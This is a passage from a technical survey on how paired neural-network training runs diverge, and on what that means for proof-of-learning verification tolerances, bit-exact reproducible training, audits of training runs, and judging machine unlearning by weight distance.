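Jiménez-González and colleagues studied an MNIST network with about 50,000 weights in more detail. At a learning rate of 10, the exponent averaged 0.68, so the gap nearly doubled at every step, but only for about 30 steps. They found no exponential growth at low learning rates. It began somewhere between rates of 1 and 10. The network reached 90% accuracy fastest at a rate of about 7.5, where the gap grew exponentially from almost every starting point. In *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026), the same three researchers compress the whole path of this network's weights into one number per step. The compressed paths still show when exponential separation ends, which matches the time the full networks take to stop resembling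 each other.

These networks are tiny and trained without random batches, but Sun, Lao and colleagues found a similar pattern with ordinary SGD in *Surprising Instabilities in Training Deep Networks and a Theoretical Analysis* (2022). They trained ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 and perturbed each update by multiplying the gradient by an odd number, such as 3, and dividing the learning rate by the same number. Mathematically the two changes cancel, but rounding can alter the last bit of the result. The weights of the perturbed and unperturbed runs separated quickly at first, then much more slowly. With a small enough constant learning rate, the differences shrank from the start, even in a run long enough to make up for the smaller steps.

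Sun and colleagues attribute the slowdown to changes in curvature as the weights move. Where the curvature is too high for the learning rate, each step overshoots and the gap grows. Overshooting can also carry the weights to a flatter region, where the same learning rate is stable and the gap stops growing. The weights may later drift back to the sharper region and repeat the cycle. Sun and colleagues derive this for a highly simplified network. In ResNet-56, part of the slowdown may come from the training schedule, which cut the learning rate tenfold every 40 epochs.

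Language-model training also stays stable where a linear analysis predicts divergence. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) replaces the real loss with a quadratic approximation at one point in training. SGD on the quadratic soon diverges, but the real training does not. The paper concludes that training stays at the point where the approximation is about to fail, either because of negative curvature or because positive curvature is too high for the learning rate.

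A short exponential burst may also reconcile these studies with Kwok and colleagues, since a few dozen steps of rapid growth would be hard to see on a curve spanning 25,000. Either way, a Lyapunov exponent alone can't predict the final weight distance, because it describes how fast the gap leaves the linear range but not where it levels off. For SGD, a theorem in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) uses the exponent to determine whether a minimum is locally stable, and the paper calls wider uses "highly nontrivial". *On the weight dynamics of learning networks* (2024) instead uses exponents from early in training to predict a small network's final loss.

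### Measurements on language models

The largest set of paired runs on language models comes from Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*. They trained a model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 500 steps. They then perturbed a copy of each checkpoint and trained the original and the perturbed copy on the same batches. They used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, so the results may not carry over to SGD.

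Sensitivity varied greatly between checkpoints. After 1,000 more steps, the distance between the weights of the copies from step 2,000 was about 0.4 times the length of the weight vector. For the copies from step 4,000, it was less than 0.015 times that length. Two more runs with different seeds also had sensitive and stable checkpoints, but at different steps, and in one of these runs the difference in sensitivity was smaller.

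Much of this variation follows the learning rate, which at step 4,000 was about a quarter of its value at step 2,000. Over the ten checkpoints of the main run, the learning rate, which can be read from the training recipe, had a correlation of 0.984 with how much the two copies' updates differed 200 steps after the perturbation. Liu and colleagues' sensitivity score, based on a linear analysis of the optimizer, had a correlation of only 0.640. When they tested on runs with new seeds, adding the score to simple measures such as the learning rate and gradient size did not consistently improve predictions. But the correlations come from only ten checkpoints of one run, and the learning rate changed together with everything else that changes during training.

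This seems to conflict with the ResNet-20 result, where sensitivity fell while the learning rate was rising, but the two experiments cover different periods of training. The earliest checkpoint that Liu and colleagues perturbed was 10% of the way through training, long after the initial drop that Kwok and colleagues saw.

Liu and colleagues also found that the size of a perturbation to the weights made little difference. In one experiment they continued training an OLMo model with 1.5 billion weights, mostly using Muon, another optimizer. At step 250 they perturbed the weights by 0.000001, 0.00001 or 0.0001 of their length. After 200 more steps, the distances were 0.00023, 0.00021 and 0.00024 of that length, so the smallest perturbation had grown more than 200-fold and the largest only about 2.4-fold. When they perturbed the weights at step 2,000, with the learning rate close to its minimum,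 the two smaller perturbations grew to about 0.000024, but the largest stayed at about 0.0001. A large enough perturbation late in training can therefore still account for most of the final distance.

When the two copies of the OLMo model trained on different batches for 200 steps, they ended about 30 times as far apart as after the smallest one-time weight perturbation. A missing training example lies between these cases, because it changes only a few batches but does so again in every epoch.

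### Weight distance and behaviour can part ways

Weight distance and loss barriers were strongly related in ResNet-20 across training recipes. ResNet-50 followed the same trend during fine-tuning, but two networks at a distance of 39 could still have a barrier of zero. The relationship was weak for vision transformers, and for BERT it ranged from weak to almost absent, depending on the task. Among the language models, OLMo-1B was the exception, with a pattern closer to that of ResNet-20, so the type of network alone doesn't explain when the relationship is weak.

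Networks with similar losses can still behave very differently. In the 77-million-weight model of Liu and colleagues, the copies from the sensitive checkpoint had nearly equal average losses after 1,000 steps, but their top predictions for the next word (or part of a word) differed about 27% of the time. Many of these differences occurred where the leading candidates had nearly equal probabilities, so a small shift was enough to change which came first.

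In the OLMo experiment with Muon, perturbing a later checkpoint left the two copies closer in weights but less alike in behaviour. Two hundred steps after the perturbation, the weight distance was about a sixth as large for the step 2,000 checkpoint as for the step 250 checkpoint, but the proportion of prompts on which both copies wrote exactly the same text was 40%, down from 59%.

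## Re-running a training log: what difference a verifier should tolerate

In proof-of-learning, a trainer keeps a log of a training run, and a verifier repeats parts of the run to see whether it gets the same weights. Jia and colleagues designed the scheme to settle disputes over who trained a model, and to check on workers who each do part of a larger training job. Floating-point noise usually keeps even an honest log from matching exactly, so the verifier needs a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as a match.

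### How the check works

The trainer saves a checkpoint every k steps, together with the list of examples in each batch, a signature of the data, and settings such as the learning rate. The verifier first tests whether the initial weights could have come from the random distribution that the trainer names. Then, in each epoch, the verifier picks the Q segments in which the logged weights moved farthest. For each segment, the verifier

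1. loads the checkpoint wₜ from the log;
2. trains for k steps on the logged batches, which gives weights w′ₜ₊ₖ;
3. measures the reproduction error, ‖w′ₜ₊ₖ − wₜ₊ₖ‖, where wₜ₊ₖ is the next logged checkpoint;
4. rejects the log if the error is larger than the tolerance δ.

Each segment starts from a logged checkpoint, so errors don't carry over from one segment to the next. Shorter segments reduce the computation needed for verification but require more storage. The ResNet-20 run had 200 epochs of 390 steps. With k = 12 steps per segment and one segment checked per epoch, the verifier repeats 2,400 of the 78,000 steps, or about 3%, but the trainer has to store 6,500 checkpoints of about 1.1 MB each, or 7 GB in total. Storing one checkpoint per epoch would take only 220 MB, but each segment would then be a full epoch, so checking one per epoch would mean repeating the entire run.

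### Between honest noise and an unrelated network

Jia and colleagues write a training step on real hardware as

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇L(wₜ; Bₜ) + zₜ

where zₜ is noise from the hardware and low-level software. The trainer and the verifier get different noise, so a logged segment and its re-run are paired runs that differ only in z. This gives the condition

largest honest reproduction error < δ < reference distance

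The upper limit on the verifier's tolerance is the reference distance, which is the distance between two independently trained networks. A verifier who tolerated that much difference would accept a network unrelated to the one in the log.

The verifier's tolerance must be at least as large as the largest error in re-running an honest segment, not just the average error, because a single failed segment is enough to reject the log. Suppose the verifier checks 200 segments, and each honest segment independently has a 99.9% chance of passing. An honest log then has a 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, chance of passing. For 99% of honest logs to pass, each segment would need a 99.995% chance.

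Jia and colleagues measured both limits for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and for the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. The errors in the table are L2 distances divided by the reference distance.

| | ResNet-20 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference distance (L2) | 71.4 | 58.2 |
| Error after re-running one step | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Error after re-running all of training | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| The same, with deterministic operations | 0.569 | 0.816 |

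Two full ResNet-20 runs with the same initial weights and the same batches ended about 68 apart, and two with different initial weights and different batches ended 71 apart. The similarity is less surprising given how sensitive ResNet-20 is to tiny changes early in training. A verifier who compared only the final weights could therefore hardly tell an honest re-run from an unrelated network. After a single step, the distances in the two cases differ by a factor of several hundred.

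The full-run error also depends on the distance measure. For ResNet-50, it was 0.815 of the reference value in L2 distance but only 0.383 in cosine distance, which ignores the vectors' lengths.

The last row of the table shows the effect of turning on deterministic operations in PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks. These operations replace some fast algorithms with repeatable ones. Turning them on slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. It reduced the ResNet-20 error by about 40% but had no effect on the ResNet-50 error, probably because the setting doesn't control the main source of noise there.

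If the setting had removed all the noise, both errors would have been zero. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) got identical results from repeated runs of ResNet-50 on the same type of GPU, and the control pairs of Kwok and colleagues also matched exactly. The values 0.569 and 0.816 therefore show how incomplete the controls were in the experiment that produced them, and a verifier today can remove more of the noise.

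### How segment length and learning rate change the error

The error grew with k, as expected, since noise had more steps to accumulate. With one checkpoint per epoch, it was still well below the reference distance. For ResNet-20, it was also below the 0.569 of a full run with deterministic operations, and saving checkpoints avoids the loss of speed and accuracy those operations cause. Jia and colleagues conclude that the trainer needs only the checkpoints that most training runs already save, about one per epoch.

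They also varied the learning rate, with k fixed at 12. This made little difference until the rate reached 1, where the error increased sharply. They suggest that training is unstable at that rate, so a tiny difference leads to distinct weights within a few steps. In the earlier one-weight example, two runs in a bowl move apart if the curvature is above 2/η. Raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 1 lowers that threshold from 20 to 2, and a network is likely to have many more directions with a curvature above 2.

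The right tolerance probably also depends on where a segment falls in the run. Sensitivity to small changes falls quickly in the first few hundred steps, so a tolerance calibrated on late segments could be too strict for early ones.

### Choosing the tolerance

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) say in their summary, *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning*, that in practice they set δ two orders of magnitude below the reference distance. This gives a δ of about 0.71 for ResNet-20, ten times the one-step error in the table, and about 0.58 for ResNet-50, five times the one-step error. The margin is comfortable for single steps but shrinks for longer segments, because the honest error grows with k and the reference distance doesn't. The rule also takes a lot of compute, because measuring the reference distance requires training at least two independent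 networks.

The original paper also suggests a rule that takes much less computation: set δ to the average size of a few gradient updates during training. The verifier can read the size of an update off the log when k is 1, or measure it while re-running a few steps. The rule is a surrogate in the sense used earlier, because it is meant to bound the honest reproduction error without a second full run.

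But the size of an update measures how far training moves the weights, while δ has to cover how much the noise moves them, and these can change independently:

- **Learning rate.** An SGD update has length η‖∇L‖. If the gradients keep about the same length, cutting the learning rate tenfold also cuts δ tenfold. Yet in the k = 12 experiment the honest error hardly changed with the learning rate below 1, so the rule could start rejecting honest logs.
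- **Segment length.** The average single-step update is the same whether the verifier re-runs one step or 390, but the honest error is much larger after 390.
- **Hardware.** If trainer and verifier use the same type of GPU with repeatable operations, the honest error can be zero. The updates are as long as before, so the rule is then far too lenient.

The rule is also coarse for single steps, because it allows an error as large as an average step. It gives a reasonable first guess at the scale of δ, but its derivation doesn't guarantee that honest errors stay below δ. Jia and colleagues say that the verifier should calibrate δ beforehand, since it depends on the hardware, the network, the data, k and the training settings.

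Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, calibrate the tolerance δ by measuring the noise directly. The verifier trains a reference network with the same recipe, re-runs segments of that training, and divides each segment's error by the distance the weights moved during it. It then sets δ a margin above the largest result. As in the low-compute rule, δ is measured in units of update size, but here the measured noise determines how many units to allow.

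This solves the main problem with the rule that needs less computation, but it requires a second training run. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the network once, mostly because of the reference run. Once that run was done, re-running the chosen segments of a submitted run took less than 1.5 seconds. The networks had only 100,000 to 500,000 weights, so a reference run was practical. For a large language model, a reference run would defeat the purpose of checking only a sample, unless the verifier could calibrate on a short stretch of training.

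The tolerance also has to cover any error the log introduces. Jia and colleagues halve the storage by saving weights as 16-bit numbers. This changes each weight of ordinary size by at most about 0.05%, so the whole vector changes by at most about 0.05% of its length. Independent networks are roughly 1.41 lengths apart, so the rounding error is at most about 0.035% of the reference distance. That is about a third of the one-step error for ResNet-20, and it would remain even if the hardware were fully repeatable.

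More recent audits of language models involve the same trade-off between storage and accuracy. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) finds that the relative L2 error of recomputed weights after fine-tuning grows with the length of the recomputed block, although it remained small in every set-up tested. When the same method re-ran a finished model instead of its training, errors in the 16-bit format bfloat16 were too large for a tolerance to be much use.

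### What the entropy theorem says about distance

Jia and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for checking short segments. They prove that the entropy of training grows linearly with the number of steps. Entropy is, roughly, the average number of bits needed to record the outcome of a random process. Once the initial weights, the batches and the settings are fixed, the noise zₜ is the only random part of a step. If the noise at each step is independent and has entropy H(z), T steps have an entropy of T × H(z). With one bit of noise per step, ten steps have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible paths. They conclude that a verifier can't reproduce a full training run, and take the large errors for full runs as confirmation.

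But entropy only counts the possible paths and doesn't measure how far apart they are. In the earlier one-weight example, with a learning rate of 0.1, suppose noise moves the weight up or down by 0.001 at every step with equal probability. Two runs start from the same weight but get independent noise. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) gap between them for three curvatures.

| Curvature | Gap multiplied at each step by | Entropy after 100 steps | Typical gap after 100 steps | Typical gap after 10,000 steps |
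|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.9 | 100 bits | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 0 | 1 | 100 bits | 0.014 | 0.14 |
| −1 | 1.1 | 100 bits | 43 | far beyond the range of the linear model |

The entropy is the same in all three cases. On the flat loss, the noise adds up like a random walk, and the gap grows with the square root of the number of steps. In the bowl, each step removes a tenth of the gap and adds at most 0.002, so the gap never exceeds 0.02. Contraction can therefore keep two runs close even though the noise never stops. Sun and colleagues found that rounding differences in ResNet-56 also shrank when the learning rate was small enough.

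Distance can also grow when there is no entropy. Srivastava and colleagues trained networks on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, seed and deterministic settings. Each type of GPU gave the same result every time, so there was only one possible path per type. But the paths differed between types, and the L2 distance between them increased during training, because different types of GPU divide up the same sum differently.

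The theorem is correct under its assumptions, but it can't be used to set δ. The distance between two runs depends on the size of the noise and on how much later training widens or narrows the gap. Its conclusion that exact reproduction is impossible does not hold if the trainer and verifier can remove the noise.

### Getting rid of the noise

If honest re-runs match bit for bit, the verifier can set δ to zero. The trainer can then publish hashes of the checkpoints instead of handing them all over in advance. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing even one bit of the file gives a completely different hash. Jia and colleagues considered using hashes to save storage but couldn't, because with noisy training even an honest verifier's hashes would not match. The verifier also can't tell from mismatched hashes whether the weights differ by a rounding error or by a lot.

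To get the same results on different GPUs, Srivastava and colleagues compute in 64-bit precision and round to 32 bits after every layer. Rounding removes most differences because they start in the last few digits, but it fails when two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. In rounding to whole numbers, for example, 0.4999 becomes 0 and 0.5001 becomes 1. The trainer therefore records how it rounded these borderline values, and the verifier rounds them the same way. This produced identical weights on all three types of GPU they tested, both in full training of ResNet-50 and in fine-tuning of the language model GPT-2.

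The verifier had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so the log has to cover far more. For ResNet-50, the compressed log took up 96 MB per step, or about 7.5 TB over the full run of roughly 78,000 steps. A checkpoint of ResNet-50's 23 million weights takes up about 92 MB, so the log needs about as much storage as saving a checkpoint at every step. For GPT-2 the method saves a lot of storage, because a language model has many weights compared with the number of intermediate results it computes.

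The alternative is to make all hardware do the arithmetic the same way. *Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, a library that performs additions in a fixed order on every device. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 GPUs for 80,957 steps. Anyone can re-run any of these steps on a single NVIDIA GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and should get the same bits.

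Training is deterministic if the same machine always gives the same result, and reproducible if different machines give the same result. Fixing the order of addition isn't enough for reproducibility. Some chips compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two, and some treat extremely small numbers as zero. Random-number generators also differ between devices. RepOps imposes one convention for each of these. The order of the training data must not depend on the number of GPUs either, or a verifier with one GPU would get different batches.

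All this made training 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than an optimised PyTorch version, depending on the number of GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers each check a few steps, because repeating the full run on one GPU would take about two and a half years at the per-GPU speed they measured on a single machine.

*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gets exact agreement with much less computation by using a property of 4-bit numbers. These numbers can only take values such as 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 6, times a shared power of two, so their products are whole multiples of a small unit. The usual 32-bit format can add these products without rounding as long as the totals stay within 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million units. Without rounding, the order of addition doesn't matter. In tests on a language model with 8 billion weights, 99.2% of matrix multiplication results stayed within the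 limit. CertiSum checks the limit during training and uses slower exact arithmetic where it can't confirm that a result is within it.

With this method, 200 steps of training gave identical weights on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. On the AMD GPUs, the weights were also identical when the work was divided among the GPUs in different ways. For comparison, the paper cites an overhead of only 2% for Megatron Core, a training library that guarantees identical results only for repeated runs of the same set-up.

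| Method | Where results match exactly | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core | repeated runs of one set-up | 2% more time |
| Srivastava and colleagues | three types of NVIDIA GPU | 20–40% more time for the trainer, 30–70% for the verifier |
| Rhyner and colleagues | AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, different divisions of the work | 12–61% more time at larger input sizes |
| Donaghy and colleagues | NVIDIA and Apple chips, ordinary processors | 5.2–6.8 times as much time |

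The percentages aren't strictly comparable because each group used its own baseline. Even so, exact agreement across manufacturers no longer has to make training several times slower. At the larger input sizes, CertiSum was still faster than ordinary 16-bit training.

### Exact replay needs more than the weights

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) requires exact equality when a client checks fine-tuning done by an outside company. In its tests on language models with 7 to 14 billion weights, 2,100 training steps matched bit for bit when run on identical software and hardware. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a much smaller set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged, so the checkpoints are small.

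To re-run part of a training log, a verifier needs a checkpoint that contains the weights, the state of the optimizer and the random-number generator, and the position in both the learning-rate schedule and the data. In SGD with a momentum of 0.9, for example, earlier gradients account for 90% of each update if the gradient stays constant. A verifier who loads the weights but starts with empty momentum will then take a first step only a tenth as long as it should be. This error is unrelated to floating-point noise, and a verifier who calibrated the tolerance δ on such re-runs would set it far too high.

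### Auditing large training runs

Some proposals for international agreements on AI also rely on re-running parts of a training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a developer hand over the full record of a run to a data centre that both sides trust, which would repeat parts of the run. A small reproduction error doesn't by itself establish that training was honest, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines re-running with other requirements, such as a verifiably random data order.

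Whether such an audit needs a tolerance depends largely on the hardware. If the trusted data centre has the same chips and software as the developer, ordinary determinism makes a tolerance unnecessary, and it can take little extra compute. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the training system of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese language model, is already deterministic from end to end.

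If the auditor's chips differ from the developer's, the developer could use reproducible arithmetic, or the auditor could imitate the developer's chips. *Hawkeye* (2026) takes the second approach and aims to reproduce the exact results of the matrix multiplication units in NVIDIA GPUs on a CPU. This wouldn't slow down the developer's training, but the auditor would also have to match operations other than matrix multiplication.

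*OVIG* (2026) argues that exact replay is still hard to add to heavily optimised training systems. It compares gradients instead of weights and accepts differences up to a limit set by experiment. Such a limit must be recalibrated when the number format changes. Rhyner and colleagues spread a model over four GPUs instead of two, with everything else the same, and found that this changed 18 times as many of its predicted words in 4-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit.

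## Comparing an unlearned network with a retrained one: what closeness proves

An auditor who re-runs a training log tries to reproduce the logged weights, whereas someone who wants their data deleted needs to know what the weights would have been without those data. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), often called the right to be forgotten, lets people demand the erasure of their personal data. But erasing a record from the dataset doesn't change a network that has already learned from it, and networks sometimes memorise training examples and leak them. Retraining from scratch without the data solves the problem, but an owner who uses approximate unlearning instead has to show that the edited weights are good enough.

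Thudi and colleagues surveyed approximate unlearning methods and found that each tended to use its own measure of success, which made claims hard to compare. They chose verification error as a common measure because, under some assumptions, a small verification error also implies closeness by several other measures.

### Four ways to judge a deletion

Because training is random, naive retraining without the deleted example can produce many different networks. Unlearning is exact if the networks it produces have the same distribution as the retrained ones. This definition can apply to either the weights or the outputs. Approximate methods allow a small difference, which researchers measure in four main ways.

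Verification error is the simplest of these once a retrained network exists.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole distributions. It is zero if they are identical and grows as they become more different, but estimating it for network weights can require many retrained networks. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) uses a version that needs much less computation and compares histograms of two networks' weights. The paper warns that matching histograms don't establish that the individual weights or the networks' behaviour agree. For example, randomly shuffling all of a network's weights would ruin the network but leave the histogram unchanged.

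Privacy-style guarantees limit how much the deletion method can shift probabilities away from those of retraining. In (ε, δ)-unlearning, every set S of possible weights must satisfy

Pr(unlearned weights in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(retrained weights in S) + δ

and the same inequality with the two networks swapped. If ε is 0 and δ is 0.01, no outcome can be more than one percentage point likelier for one network than for the other.

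Membership inference is an attack that uses a network's outputs to infer whether the network was trained on a given example. It often works by measuring the loss, because networks tend to have a lower loss on examples they were trained on. If the attack classifies the deleted example as not in the training data, the owner can present this as evidence of deletion. But the attack can also wrongly classify an example as training data when the network was never trained on it.

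### From close weights to similar densities

The main theoretical argument for verification error concerns the probability density of the final weights. Thudi and colleagues fix the initial weights w₀ and train for m epochs on n examples, one example at a time. An ordering I lists the examples in the order training uses them. Removing the example x* from every epoch, without reordering the rest, gives a shorter ordering I′. Without rounding noise, the two runs would end at the weights w_I and w_I′.

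Noise adds a random vector to the final weights. If its density is p, the density of the final weights for ordering I is p(w − w_I), which is the same hill moved so that it is centred on w_I. Suppose p is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that moving a distance s changes its value by at most L × s. Then, at any weights w,

|p(w − w_I) − p(w − w_I′)| ≤ L × ‖w_I − w_I′‖

All orderings are equally likely, so averaging over them gives the overall densities P (trained with x*) and P′ (retrained without it). This is Lemma 1:

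|P(w) − P′(w)| ≤ L × d

where d is the average distance between the paired runs. Now let an unlearning method add an update u_I to the weights w_I. The same steps give Corollary 1, in which P″ is the density of the unlearned weights:

|P″(w) − P′(w)| ≤ L × v

v is the average of ‖w_I + u_I − w_I′‖ over all orderings, which is the average verification error without noise. In a network with a single weight and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, L is about 24, so if the average verification error is 0.01, the densities differ by at most 0.24, about 6% of the noise density's peak.

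The proof needs four assumptions:

1. Each batch holds one example. The experiments of Thudi and colleagues use larger batches, and they leave the extension of the theory to later work.
2. All runs start from the same fixed initial weights.
3. The noise has the same Lipschitz density for every ordering, with or without x*, although removing x* shortens the run by m steps.
4. The unlearning update depends only on the initial weights and the ordering. Single-gradient unlearning, which Thudi and colleagues propose, meets this condition by adding back gradients of x* computed at w₀. Amnesiac unlearning doesn't. It records the weight updates during training and later reverses those that involved x*, and these updates depend on the noise of that particular run.

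The third assumption is the most doubtful. Sensitivity to small disturbances can vary greatly over a run, so the noise in the final weights probably depends on the path training took. The assumption also fails for fully deterministic training, where there is no noise to spread the weights out and L is not finite.

### How much the density bound guarantees

Even if all four assumptions hold, Corollary 1 is weaker than it seems, because it limits the difference between densities rather than probabilities. Thudi and colleagues write that a limit of b on the density difference gives a guarantee similar to differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = b, though they add that their noise assumptions prevent a strict guarantee. But δ has to limit the difference in probability for any set of weights, and a small density difference doesn't ensure this. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 400 never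 rises above 0.001. Two such curves differ by at most 0.001 everywhere, even if their centres are 4,000 apart, in which case an observer could nearly always tell which one a sample came from.

In high dimensions, the bound is also informative only when the verification error is very small. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and independent across weights, with standard deviation σ in each. Neither density can exceed the peak of the noise density, so the corollary adds information only if L × v is below that peak, which requires v to be less than about 1.65σ. For ResNet-20, which has 274,000 weights, two repeats of the same run would typically end about 740σ apart. The average verification error would have to be about 450 times smaller than this distance for the bound to add information.

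Unlearning can also succeed when the verification error is large. Suppose a network has one weight and two equally likely data orderings. Retraining ends at 0 with the first ordering and 1 with the second, while unlearning ends at 1 with the first and 0 with the second. Both methods produce the same distribution of weights, so the unlearning is exact, but the verification error is 1 for either ordering. An appendix to *Unrolling SGD* offers a bound on the verification error when unlearning succeeds, but the calculation limits only the distance between the average retrained weight and the average unlearned weight, which are both 0.5 in this example.

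### Close weights and similar outputs

Thudi and colleagues give a second, simpler argument for verification error, based on the fact that outputs vary continuously with the weights. Near the retrained weights, a small verification error v changes the output by at most K × v, for some constant K that depends on the input. A finite dataset has a largest K, so

‖M″(xᵢ) − M′(xᵢ)‖ ≤ K × v for every example xᵢ

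where M″ is the unlearned network and M′ the retrained one. With infinitely many inputs there may be no largest K. In the one-weight network f(x) = ax, for example, changing a by 0.01 changes the output by 0.01 × |x|, which has no limit if x can be any number.

However, K is unknown, and it can be very large because small changes compound from layer to layer. For example, if 50 layers in a chain each multiply their input by 1, the output equals the input. Raising every weight by 2% changes the weight vector by 2% of its length, but makes the output 1.02⁵⁰, or about 2.7, times as large.

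In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) flipped the signs of randomly chosen first-layer weights in five image classifiers, which moved the weight vector by at most 2% of its length. Accuracy fell by between 12% and 82%, depending on the network. In the worst case, the altered network classified 99% of the images differently from the original. An unlearning update of the same length might do less damage, because these changes were all in the first layer, which every later layer depends on. Still, the experiment shows that we can't call a distance of 2% small without knowing where in the network the changes are.

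Two networks can have similar outputs but different weights, for example when one is a copy of the other with its neurons reordered. Weight distance can therefore rank unlearning methods badly. In *Loss is Not Behavior*, Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026) used several methods to remove a whole class from a small network trained on MNIST. Networks at similar distances from the retrained one could have very different outputs.

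In *MUBox*, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) compare 23 unlearning methods. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, then used each method to remove 1,000 of the 5,000 training images of one class. The table shows three of the methods beside naive retraining, with normalised distances.

| Method | Distance to retrained network | Accuracy on test images | Accuracy on forgotten images |
|---|---|---|---|
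| Naive retraining | 0 | 93.0% | 93.4% |
| PGU | 0.0208 | 91.5% | 91.8% |
| SSD | 0.0208 | 82.4% | 0% |
| Second-order | 0.0208 | 93.2% | 100% |

The retrained network still recognises most of the forgotten images because it learned from the other 4,000 of that class. PGU recognises about as many of them as the retrained network does. SSD recognises far fewer, and the second-order method seems to have forgotten nothing. Verification error doesn't distinguish between the three methods.

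The distances are probably identical because they mostly reflect the distance between the original and the retrained network. The second-order method left nearly all the scores unchanged, so it presumably hardly moved the weights, and 0.0208 must be roughly that original distance. A small edit barely changes the distance unless it moves the weights towards the retrained network. If two networks are 100 apart and an edit moves one of them by 10 at a right angle to the line between them, the new distance is √(100² + 10²), or about 100.5.

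### Verification error and membership inference

Thudi and colleagues also checked whether verification error agrees with membership inference. They used the privacy risk score, which estimates the probability that the network was trained on an example from the network's loss on it. To calibrate the score, they trained a separate network on half the training set and compared its losses on examples it was and wasn't trained on.

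They then trained 27 triplets of networks, varying the learning rate, batch size, length of training and other settings. Each triplet had an original network, one retrained without x*, and one from which amnesiac unlearning had removed x*. The correlation between verification error and the unlearned network's risk score was −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100. If a lower verification error reliably went with a lower risk score, both correlations would be clearly positive.

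This is good evidence that neither measure can replace the other when comparing training set-ups, but weaker evidence about how the two relate within one set-up. Each triplet used different settings, which can change the weight distance and the risk score for unrelated reasons. The sample is also small. If each correlation was computed from 27 points, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.60 to 0.10 for CIFAR-10 and about −0.40 to 0.36 for CIFAR-100. Amnesiac unlearning also violates the fourth assumption of Corollary 1, so the experiment doesn't test the corollary.

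The difference between the two networks' risk scores would have been a better quantity to compare with verification error than the unlearned network's score alone. As verification error approaches zero, the unlearned network's score should approach that of the retrained network, which needn't be low. An ordinary picture of a cat may get a high score from a network that never saw it, simply because the network recognizes cats well.

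A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Single-gradient unlearning roughly halved the deleted example's risk score in normally trained networks. Adding a training penalty that kept the weights closer to their starting point greatly reduced verification error but had no consistent effect on the risk score.

Membership inference is also an imperfect test of unlearning. Li and colleagues ran five attacks on the retrained network from their one-class experiment, which had never seen the 1,000 forgotten images. The attacks classified 6.6%, 13.7%, 18.8%, 96.3% and 100% of these images as unseen. The last two attacks also classified all 1,000 as unseen when run on the original network, which had trained on them.

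*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that methods without formal guarantees need testing with strong attacks, since a weak attack may miss information the network retains. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) reports that most studies still compare an attack's success on the unlearned network with its success on a retrained one. It proposes a statistical test that uses only the unlearned network's outputs, which would avoid the retraining.

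### One retrained network is a noisy yardstick

An owner who wants to avoid retraining can't use verification error, but researchers can use it to test a method on networks small enough to retrain. Even then, one retrained network is only one sample of what retraining could produce.

In *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the data split among ten participants, then retrained three times without one participant. The weight distance between two of the retrained networks was 141.9, and the distance from one of those two to the original network was 141.8. The original was therefore as close to a retrained network as a second retrained network was, although it had forgotten nothing. Accuracy on the missing participant's data easily distinguished them, at 99% for the original and 79–80% for the three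 retrained networks.

Wei and colleagues conclude that weight distance is not an effective measure of unlearning. Their result rules out comparing independently trained networks, but Thudi and colleagues use paired runs, which removes most of the irrelevant variation if the runs have little time to separate. Pairing may not help much over a long run, since ResNet-20 pairs that differed by one tiny change at the start ended as clearly different networks.

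Another remedy is to compare the unlearned network with many retrained ones. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) defines the reference as the distribution of networks that retraining could produce. This is closer to the definition of exact unlearning, but it requires many retraining runs, and even one takes too much computation for everyday use.

Thudi and colleagues admit that they can't say how small a verification error must be to be acceptable, and they suggest that the answer depends on the purpose of the deletion. A natural first check is whether the unlearned network is closer to its paired retrained network than the original network was. If it isn't, the unlearning has achieved nothing by this measure, but even a smaller distance doesn't show that the remaining gap is harmless.

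### When training has several stages

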